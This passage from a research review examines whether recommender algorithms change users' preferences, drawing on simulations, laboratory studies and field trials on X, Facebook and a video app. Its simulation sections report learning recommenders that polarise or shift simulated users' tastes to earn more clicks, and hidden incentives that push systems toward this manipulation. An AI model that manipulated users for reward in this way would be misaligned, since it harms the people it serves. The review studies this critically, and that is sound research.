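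Designers may also misjudge how far ahead their system plans. A recommender might predict how much more a user will watch in the session after each candidate video, then pick the video with the highest prediction. It plans only one choice at a time. But when the company deploys it, records new sessions and retrains it, the new predictions include the effects of the system's own later choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, repeated retraining arrives at the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session. They cite YouTube's use of session watch time in 2016 as an example. In practice, predictions are imperfect, users and content keep changing, and platforms filter and reorder the results, all of which could weaken the effect.

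### Hidden incentives

Three early studies used simulated users to test whether learning systems would act on such incentives. In each, the researchers designed the users to change in response to recommendations, so the results are evidence about the learning systems and not about people.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a system scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. They call an incentive hidden when acting on it would raise the score but the training method keeps the system from learning to do so, for example by counting only immediate results.

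In one test, a program played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. Training that counts only the current round should teach the program never to cooperate, and ordinary training did. The researchers then kept the reward the same but added an outer loop, which trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, because copies that had cooperated earlier had the resulting points when the outer loop compared scores, and so tended to be kept.

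The same thing could happen without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also counted only the current round, yet it cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated in rounds that its earlier cooperation had already improved. Its estimate of the value of cooperating therefore included the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

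Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. When an article appeared in the top position, the user's interest in its topic rose, and types of user who liked the article became more likely to return. An outer loop that selected for accuracy made the recommender more accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, those with the outer loop had changed their users more than those without it when accuracy was above 60 per cent, but less when it was lower. This suggests that only fairly capable systems took advantage of being able to change their users.

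The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learning systems among copies of the environment. If one system changes its copy for later gain, the next system to use that copy gets the benefit. The remedy worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

A company also operates an outer loop when it runs several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement. By then, each version has had a month to change its users. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes a more automated process, in which AI agents redesign a recommender's reward and validate the designs in live use, where evidence of user satisfaction takes days or weeks to arrive. This kind of selection could favor versions that change people, but its existence does not show that it has done so.

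### Polarising users to win later clicks

In the news recommender, the outer loop sped up a change that was already under way. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tested whether a system would give up clicks to change a user. Its Q-learning recommender offered each simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for instance, at first clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. Because there is evidence that opposing views can polarise social media users, the researchers made each article from the opposing side increase a partisan user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 75 per cent.

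For left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it mostly showed left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users. With a strong-left user, each right-wing article brings in 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one, so seven of them bring in 2.1 fewer. If those seven pushed the user all the way to the limit, 15 later left-wing articles would bring in 5.25 extra clicks.

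The system used its polarising strategy on partisan users who had not appeared in its training, but not on centrists, whose preferences it could not change. Together, these results are good evidence that it was exploiting the effect built into the simulation.

However, polarising users earned only slightly more reward than a simple alternative policy, which made random recommendations for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The alternative was not harmless either, as ten random articles would include about three from the opposing side. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the small gain worrying, because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy when a safer one was almost as good. It also supports Freitas-Groff's doubts, since the simulated world was designed to reward deliberate polarisation. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic form of Q-learning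 because it provably converges on the best policy. The larger neural-network systems that platforms use have no such guarantee, and might miss a small advantage.

### Measuring and penalising the shift

In a 2022 paper, Carroll, Russell and colleagues compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that maximised engagement over a longer horizon. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle, initially near 130 degrees. Users tended to adopt tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. They chose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 degrees and, especially, near 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their tastes there.

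The researchers scored users' choices against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed, which stood in for how tastes change naturally. They also trained versions of both systems that lost reward for choices that scored poorly against the initial and random-feed tastes.

| System | Engagement (tastes at the time) | Score by initial tastes | Score by natural evolution |
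|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long horizon raised engagement by 31 per cent, but users ended up choosing things that had almost no value by their initial tastes. The short-horizon system pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. Adding the penalty to the long-horizon system largely prevented the shift but cut engagement by 30 per cent. The paper describes this loss as slight, but it might be serious for a company that depends on engagement.

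The researchers also trained a model to infer tastes from 7,500 recorded sequences of menus and choices. The model correctly ranked the long-horizon system and its penalised version, but it overestimated the unpenalised version's combined score at 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33. Companies could try this method on their own logs before launching a new recommender. It requires a rule for how tastes turn into choices, but it still worked with some error in that rule.

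Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users, and that real settings may differ. The result depended largely on the points on the circle where users became more predictable. The experiment shows that Russell's mechanism can operate when predictable users are more engaged and a feed can make people more predictable.

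Since then, developers have continued to optimise recommenders over longer horizons. *RecoMind* (2025) presents a method for optimising web-scale recommenders over whole sessions instead of predicting single actions, and reports better session metrics. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) trains a recommender on simulated users who get bored with repetitive content and leave early, so a long-horizon system can earn more reward by offering variety. Higher engagement over a session could come from better matching, more variety or changed tastes, so it doesn't show whether a system gains by changing its users.

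### What would count as evidence in a deployed product

Kasirzadeh and Evans turn the forum commenter's thought experiment into a formal criterion. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect later preferences. The system that polarised partisan users meets this criterion, but the one-step clickbait system does not, because it would show clickbait whether or not users became disillusioned.

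To apply the criterion to a real product, researchers would have to show both that the feed changes preferences and that the changed users produce more engagement. The equal-menu test, with a comparison group, would show whether preferences change. zdgroff proposed a similar comparison to see whether people exposed to a recommender become more predictable. A commenter objected that a positive result would not show why the system had made its recommendations.

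To test whether a recommender gains by changing its users, a company would need to train a second version that got no reward for changing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss one way to do this, which is to model the user's preferences at the start and reward the system for the clicks that this model predicts, whatever the user later does. If the ordinary version kept showing items that lost clicks at first and gained them later through a change in taste, and the second version did not, that would be strong evidence that the ordinary version was exploiting its influence. Researchers would still have to rule out other reasons for showing items that lose clicks at first, such as learning about the user or introducing an unfamiliar channel. They would also have to allow for the second version falling out of date as people's tastes changed naturally.

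None of the simulation studies comes close to showing that a learning system on a live platform gains by changing its users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and in 2024 Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies. The theory and the simulations support Russell's account of what such a system could learn, but they do not establish his claim that social media algorithms had already learned it.

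## Laboratory experiments on exposure, choice and recommendation

Laboratory experiments, unlike simulations, can test whether real people's preferences change when they see something repeatedly, when they choose it, or when a system predicts that they will like it. Because participants are randomly assigned, a difference between groups can't be explained by preferences that would have changed anyway. The weakness of these experiments is that most sessions last under an hour, while people use feeds for years.

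### Repeated exposure

The psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed the mere exposure effect in 1968, arguing that familiarity alone, without any reward, makes people like things more. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* lists his evidence, which included correlations between how common a word is and how favourably people judge it, and between familiarity with music and liking for it. Liking could also cause familiarity, since people replay music they already enjoy, so Zajonc also ran experiments showing people nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces, some of them up to 25 times. People judged the items more favourably the more often they had seen them.

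Liking rises most steeply over the first few exposures. Simply Psychology cites a 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves relating liking to exposure, which found that liking typically peaks and then declines. The decline appeared for things people saw but not for things they heard.

Psychologists disagree about why repeated exposure to something makes people like it more. One theory is that familiar things take less effort to process, and people mistake this ease for liking. Another is that people are wary of anything new until they have met it a few times without harm.

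The worked example of a two-topic feed assumed that each showing shifts taste by the same rule, regardless of how many came before. The experiments support this for early showings, but the later decline in liking suggests that repeating an item eventually stops making people like it more. A cooking feed, however, usually shows new videos on the same topic rather than repeating one, and experiments with single words and faces don't show whether people tire of a topic as they tire of a picture.

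### Liking what one has chosen

Feeds also prompt people to make repeated choices. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice design to study how choosing affects preferences. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall. Researchers add the rise and the fall together and call the total the spread.

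The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance. People feel uncomfortable about having given up something attractive or accepted something flawed, and they adjust their tastes to reduce the discomfort. Another explanation is that people infer what they like from what they have done. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes a jam tasting in which experimenters secretly switched the jars, and participants then justified a choice they had not made. If either explanation is right, a click could strengthen the preference behind it, regardless of what the feed shows next.

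*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that the free-choice design can produce a spread between the ratings of chosen and rejected items even when nobody's preferences have changed. Ratings are imprecise, so two items with the same rating are seldom equally liked, and the choice reveals which one the person already liked more.

Suppose 200 people each rate posters A and B at 7 out of 10. In fact, half of them like A at 8 and B at 6, and the other half like B at 8 and A at 6. Their ratings hide this because each rating comes out one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. Everybody then chooses a poster, and 80 per cent pick the one they like more. When they rate the posters again, the errors average out, so the average ratings are:

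chosen poster: (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 6) = 7.6

rejected poster: (0.8 × 6) + (0.2 × 8) = 6.4

The chosen poster has gained 0.6 points and the rejected one has lost 0.6, a spread of 1.2, although everyone likes both posters exactly as much as before. The spread reflects preferences people already had, which the researchers have mistaken for new ones.

Adding a group that rates the items twice without choosing does not fix this. Researchers who used such a group typically dropped the participants who chose the item they had rated lower, about a quarter of the total. They were therefore comparing only people whose choice matched their first rating with a group that still included everyone.

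The same mistake can affect studies of choices alone. In one experiment, four-year-olds chose between two stickers, A and B, that they seemed to like equally. Those who took A then chose between B and a third sticker, C, which they also seemed to like equally. They picked B only 37 per cent of the time, and the experimenters concluded that rejecting B had made it less attractive. But this result is no evidence of change, because children with fixed tastes would also pick B about a third of the time. Of the six ways to rank three stickers, three put A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB), and C ranks above B in two of those three.

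Chen and Risen also offered a general proof that the design produces a spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi's *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015) showed that the proof is wrong as stated, though it can be repaired in a particular case. Experiments have nevertheless confirmed that the problem is real.

### Experiments without the artefact

One remedy is to have a comparison group choose after the second rating. In the poster example, this group would also show a spread of 1.2, which its choices could not have caused. Any extra spread among people who chose between the two ratings would be the effect of choosing.

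Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the two they had first placed seventh and ninth. On average, the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one among students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 among those who chose after it, a difference well within chance. In a second experiment, 100 students knew that they would receive the print they chose. The average gains were 1.94 and 0.94 places, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

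Another remedy is to stop choices from reflecting preferences. If the people in the poster example had picked at random, the expected spread would have been zero. *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010) reports an experiment in which participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed up too briefly to read, but the screen showed only nonsense strings. They later raised their ratings of the destinations they thought they had picked, but not of those a computer had picked for them.

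*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) pooled four experiments that had corrected for the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the traditional design. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 corrected studies covering 2,191 people and found an effect of 0.40. Choosing something does seem to raise people's ratings of it, by perhaps two-thirds as much as psychologists once thought.

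It is less clear how long the effect lasts. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people still gave higher ratings to holiday destinations three years after choosing them. But people made the comparison choices only at the end of the three years, and Izuma and Murayama point out that these may have differed from the original choices in how random they were. They add that the study did not report a significant difference between the two conditions after three years.

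It is also unclear whether the effect extends from ratings to later choices. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, used lotteries with real payouts. One target lottery had a 32 per cent chance of paying £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50. Participants first chose between each target and an alternative that was randomly set to be obviously worse or obviously better, which determined whether they chose or rejected the target. They then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

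The lottery result is good evidence that choosing something does not automatically make people choose it again. It is weaker evidence about feeds, because people have little room to change their minds about the value of a lottery with stated odds, while the appeal of a video is as vague as that of a holiday destination. An obvious choice also creates no dissonance, since the person gives up nothing of value. But most scrolling creates no dissonance either, since a person who skips a video gives up almost nothing. If dissonance is the main reason that choices change preferences, a single click probably does little to entrench a preference.

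### When a predicted rating changes the real one

Many recommenders display a prediction, such as the number of stars a viewer is likely to give a film. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) tested whether false predictions changed people's ratings of things they had just watched or read.

In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a television comedy. The researchers told some of them that a recommender had predicted they would rate it 1.5 out of 5, and told others that it had predicted 4.5. Among those who saw the prediction before the episode, the average rating was 2.78 after the low prediction and 3.48 after the high one, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. The average among people who saw no prediction was 3.22.

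In the second experiment, a working recommender predicted how each viewer would rate a show they had not seen before. The researchers showed some viewers the unaltered prediction and raised or lowered it by 1.5 points for others. On average, viewers who saw the raised figure rated their show 0.40 points above the unaltered prediction, and those who saw the lowered figure rated it 0.12 points below. Showing the unaltered prediction had no effect compared with showing none.

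In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predicted ratings that the researchers had altered by varying amounts. Ratings shifted by an average of 0.35 points for each point of distortion. A later journal article, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), also reports that the effect grows in proportion to the distortion.

The predictions could have changed how much people liked the shows and jokes, or only how they rated them. If a high prediction made an episode more enjoyable, it should have raised ratings more when people saw it before watching than when they saw it afterwards. In the first experiment, the gap between the high and low groups was 0.70 points when the prediction came before the episode and 0.55 when it came afterwards, a difference well within chance. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the prediction probably influences people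 as they decide on a rating.

When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap shrank to 0.25 points and was no longer significant, so viewers were evidently giving the prediction some weight as a judgement about the show rather than simply copying a number. In *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*, the same researchers note that recommendations also influence economic behaviour, so the effect may go beyond rating scales. Even so, somebody who pays more for a highly rated film may be trusting the rating without liking the film any better. None of the three experiments tested whether participants would later choose more shows or jokes of the same kind, so they show a change in what participants reported but don't establish that their preferences shifted.

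A change in the ratings users report is enough to mislead a recommender, even if their preferences stay the same. Suppose a viewer would have rated a film 3, but the system wrongly predicts 4. If the rating shifts by 0.35 points for each point of error in the prediction shown, the viewer gives the film 3.35. The system then measures its error as 0.65 instead of 1 and adds the inflated rating to its model of the viewer's taste. Such ratings are hard to correct afterwards because the size of the shift varies so much between people and items. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* recommends designing the rating screen to prevent the bias.

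### Slanted recommendations on a YouTube-like site

Unlike in those experiments, participants in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) could choose what to watch, on a site built to resemble YouTube. The paper reports four experiments with 8,883 participants in the United States.

In three of the experiments, each participant started with an assigned video about gun control or the minimum wage. The site then offered four recommendations drawn from YouTube's, and the participant picked one to watch next, up to five videos in total. A balanced version always offered two videos from each side of the debate, while a slanted version offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with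 either side at random. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and participants answered questions about the policy a week before and immediately after.

The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12.

The menu alone could account for shifts of this size. On the slanted site, a person who clicked at random would have a 75 per cent chance of staying on the starting side at the first choice. The chance falls to 62.5 per cent at the second choice, because anyone who has switched sides now gets a menu slanted the other way, and to about 56 and 53 per cent at the third and fourth. The average over the four choices is 62 per cent, 12 points higher than on the balanced site. The shifts therefore look like narrowed exposure. Existing preferences also played a part, since liberals and conservatives on both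 versions chose their own side's videos 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by clicking at random.

Moderates on the balanced site always had two videos from each side to choose from, which is close to an equal-menu test. Those who started with a conservative video were about as likely to pick liberal videos afterwards as those who started with a liberal one, so one video did not detectably change what they wanted to watch.

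Slanted menus also affected how long some moderates stayed. In one experiment, those who had started with a liberal video spent 7.3 minutes longer on the slanted site than on the balanced one. In another, those who had started with a conservative video spent 4.9 minutes less on the slanted site. A recommender trained on watch time would therefore have favoured slanted menus for the first group and balanced menus for the second, although neither group's opinions had detectably changed.

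Liu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative. Slanted recommendations had a detectable effect in only two cases, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. A shift of 0.05 is what would result if one person in five moved one step on every five-point question. On the site with slanted recommendations, the side taken by the starting video slightly affected moderates' opinions, which shows that the measure could detect persuasion.

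The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory, that recommendations become steadily more extreme and make viewers more extreme too. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or grew more extreme. The escalation had no detectable effect on their opinions. Almost 90 per cent of participants said they had learned something new, which fits Freitas-Groff's point that people can gain information from a feed without changing what they want.

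Liu and colleagues defend the length of their sessions by noting that the typical persuasion experiment they reviewed exposed people to its material for only 101 seconds. But people on both versions of the site spent their sessions watching political videos, and the difference in the mix, 12 percentage points over four choices, comes to about half a video. The site also responded only to the last video watched, so it adapted far less than a real feed can. The results are strong evidence that a slightly more partisan feed does not quickly radicalise most viewers on these two issues. They provide much less evidence about what people like to watch, because the main outcome was policy opinion.

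### From one session to several months

Whether small effects matter over months depends on how much of each one survives. Suppose every session moves a person's opinion by an amount e in the same direction, and a fraction k of the accumulated change is left by the next session. Over many sessions, the total approaches

e / (1 − k)

Suppose each session produces a change, e, of 0.01 on Liu and colleagues' scale, which is smaller than their experiments could reliably detect. If half the accumulated change survives between sessions (k = 0.5), the total never exceeds 0.02. If 95 per cent survives (k = 0.95), the total approaches 0.2, equivalent to four people in five moving one step on every question. A single-session experiment can put an upper limit on e but cannot be used to estimate k.

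The effect of each session could also shrink as people tire of a subject, as the exposure experiments suggest, or grow as the system learns what works on a particular person. A laboratory study that assigns everybody the same recommendation rule cannot detect that growth. It can also miss a small group of unusually susceptible people, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out such a group. Experiments on live platforms can run for weeks or months and measure the accumulated change directly, but they give researchers less control over what people see.

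## Field experiments on live platforms

In a field experiment on a live platform, researchers randomly assign users to different versions and compare the groups weeks or months later. Many of these experiments concern politics rather than taste, and their results seem at first to conflict.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 the social network X let users choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The "For you" tab used an algorithm that reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users to one tab or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the trial, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and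 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for the first group and off for the second.

The table gives the raw results in per cent, except for the priorities row, which gives an average score from 0 to 100 for sharing Republican priorities such as inflation, immigration and crime.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
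|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Shares Republican priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Does not view President Zelensky positively | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Turning on the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The gap on the Trump investigations amounts to about one person in 18, and the gap on Zelensky to about one in 14. Party allegiance and affective polarisation (the difference between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one) did not detectably change.

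Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. This half of the trial had three times as many participants as the other, so a small sample can't explain the result. The index rose by an estimated 0.017 standard deviations, and the published P value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching the algorithm off had undone the effect of switching it on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12.

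Gauthier and colleagues also compared the first 100 posts in the algorithmic and chronological feeds of participants who agreed to install a browser extension. Conservative posts were 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3 per cent more common. Posts from political activists were 27 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed, while posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common.

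The sample was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups, but the change in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. This looks more like entrenchment than a shift in preferences. The change is also partly one of belief. Someone who sees fewer news reports and more activists' posts may come to think differently about a war or a criminal investigation without changing what they want from politics or from a feed.

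### Accounts that outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts from conservative activists, and some users follow those activists. If they later switch the algorithm off, the chronological feed still includes the activists' posts, so the political content they see changes less than it otherwise would.

The early steps of this explanation have direct support. Switching the algorithm on made people more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, and had no significant effect on how many liberal accounts or news outlets they followed. But the samples are small. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, so the rise from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent in the table is a difference of about ten people.

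They also looked at what the chronological tab would have shown these users, which separates the effect of the newly followed accounts from the algorithm's other effects. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher among people who had switched the algorithm on than among people who had not. This is surprisingly large, given that the share of people following any such account rose by 3.7 points. The two figures come from different subsamples, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

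The conclusion that the algorithm's effect lasts after people switch it off is an inference. Nobody in the trial switched the algorithm on and then off again, and everyone answered the final survey while still on the assigned feed. The evidence comes from people who had used the algorithm before the trial, whose opinions and followed accounts stayed much the same when they switched it off.

If the algorithm moves people to a new position and something then holds them there, those who had just switched it on should resemble its long-time users. In the table, they do so to within 2 points on the three political questions, while those who stayed on the chronological feed are 4 to 8 points lower. This check is rough because people choose their own feed, and those who had chosen the chronological one were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Reweighting the groups to match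 on such traits did not remove the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

Even if the effect lasts, followed accounts may not be the reason, because an opinion can persist after people stop seeing the posts that prompted it. A better test would switch users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks, return them all to the chronological feed, and remove the newly followed accounts for a random half. If opinions drifted back only in that half, the followed accounts would be sustaining the effect.

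The newly followed accounts are also ambiguous evidence about taste. A follow is a revealed preference, but some users may always have been inclined to enjoy conservative activists and simply not come across them before, which would be preference discovery. The trial did not offer users an equal menu of posts, before or after, that could distinguish this from a taste the feed had created.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

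During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta had run a similar experiment in one direction only. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes how they moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023).

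The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. It showed them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Over three months, the feed did not significantly change how polarised they were on the issues, how they felt about the two parties or how much they knew about politics.

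A second Meta experiment left the algorithm on but changed how it ranked content. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. For half of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of all content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. These sources supplied 36 per cent of what those users saw, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. Sources with the opposite leaning made up less than half of the difference, and politically neutral sources made up the rest.

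The researchers measured eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation and positions on issues, and detected no effect on any of them. They could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction.

The users' behaviour is more informative about taste. They interacted less with like-minded sources overall because they saw fewer posts from them, but they became more likely to interact with each like-minded post they did see and less likely to interact with each post from the other side. Their taste for like-minded content therefore showed no sign of weakening after three months of a more mixed feed, although it should have weakened if the old feed had been sustaining it. The evidence is imperfect, because the like-minded posts still shown after the demotion were probably those the ranking system had scored highest, and so the most appealing.

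### Direction, platform or period

The direction of the switch explains much of the apparent conflict between these results. Guess and colleagues switched an algorithm off and found no change in attitudes, and the comparable half of the X trial found the same. The results conflict only when switching the algorithm off on Facebook is compared with switching it on at X. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced people's exposure to like-minded sources instead of increasing it, and they had warned that an increase might do more to polarise people than a decrease does to calm them.

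Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effects of changing people's Facebook feeds varied with how long they had been members. If years on Facebook had already fixed people's attitudes, newer users might have responded more, so this counts a little against applying the X explanation to Facebook. But most Facebook users in 2020 were hardly new to social media.

The platforms also differ in how much political content they carry. Content that Meta classified as political made up 6.9 per cent of what the median US Facebook user saw. Gauthier and colleagues classified about half of the posts in X's algorithmic feed as political. The two classifiers differ, but the gap is so wide that a change in ranking affects far more political material on X. Nobody has published a trial that switches Facebook's algorithm on for people used to a chronological feed, so researchers cannot yet say whether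 the platform or the direction of the switch matters more.

Timing seems less important. The Meta trials took place during a presidential campaign, when many people have made up their minds, and the X trial in a quieter summer, but two later experiments changed political feelings during the 2024 campaign. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to re-rank posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gave 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months. The alternatives promoted material such as constructive posts, content likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news.

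Across the five alternatives, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues put the effect in the ten-day experiment at 2.1 degrees. Both experiments selected posts by their content, whereas a chronological feed only removes the ranking. On Meta's platforms, the chronological feed also showed people more political and untrustworthy material.

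The two figures also suggest that small effects on political feeling do not keep building up. If 99 per cent of each day's accumulated change survived to the next day, the total after six months would be almost nine times the total after ten days. If 95 per cent survived, it would be two and a half times the ten-day total. But the six-month experiment produced a slightly smaller change than the ten-day one. The comparison is rough because the feeds differed and the six-month experiment altered them on desktop computers but not in mobile apps.

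These trials settle little about whether a platform gains by changing its users. The feeds that reduced polarisation lowered daily use by 0.37 minutes per person on Facebook but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the changes in opinion on X may be a by-product of ranking for attention. The X trial fits that account well, since posts on the algorithmic tab had nearly five times as many likes as those on the chronological one. It provides no evidence that X promoted conservative posts for their effect on readers.

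All these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users, while everyone else kept posting as before. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) points out that people also learn from ranking which kinds of posts spread, and this changes which posts are available to see. A trial that compares individual readers misses this effect because both groups draw on the same supply of posts.

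### A sleep reminder that raised late-night use

An experiment on a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users comes closer to measuring taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Shilei Luo, Song Yao and Dennis Zhang, describes a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded friendly clips, most under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the app raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in that user's feed.

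The researchers compared 100,000 of these users, who were eligible for the bonus, with a control group of 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the eligible users used the app 14.75 per cent more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 per cent more overall. Only 18 per cent of them had a reminder clip in their feed, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. If the clips caused the whole difference, late-night use rose by 93 per cent among the people who saw one because of the campaign.

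The effects outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect during the campaign, which suggests that the random assignment worked.

Luo, Yao and Zhang explain the result in four steps:

1. The app underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any. It therefore collected little evidence of its mistake, and small signals were not enough to make it change its recommendations.
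2. The bonus pushed a celebrity clip into the feed that would otherwise have ranked too low.
3. Users' responses to the clip gave the app new data about their interests.
4. The app updated its recommendations, and the new ones continued after the bonus had ended.

They interpret this as preference discovery, arguing that the users had liked such content all along and only the system's estimate changed. The best evidence is the change in what the app recommended. Categories that tended to appear in the same feeds as celebrity content before the experiment, such as games, anime and sport, gained share of recommendations, while less related ones, such as books and cars, lost it. If users had merely enjoyed the clip or found it novel, there would be no obvious reason for their mix of recommended videos to differ for the next eight weeks.

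### Discovery, shift or habit

The number of videos a person plays in a category equals the number the app recommends multiplied by the share of those that the person watches:

videos played = videos recommended × watch rate

Watch rates rose in almost every category, though they could have stayed the same if the app had only corrected how much of each category it offered. In the campaign week, for example, the app recommended 7.3 per cent more games videos and people played 10.0 per cent more, so the watch rate for games rose by about 2.5 per cent.

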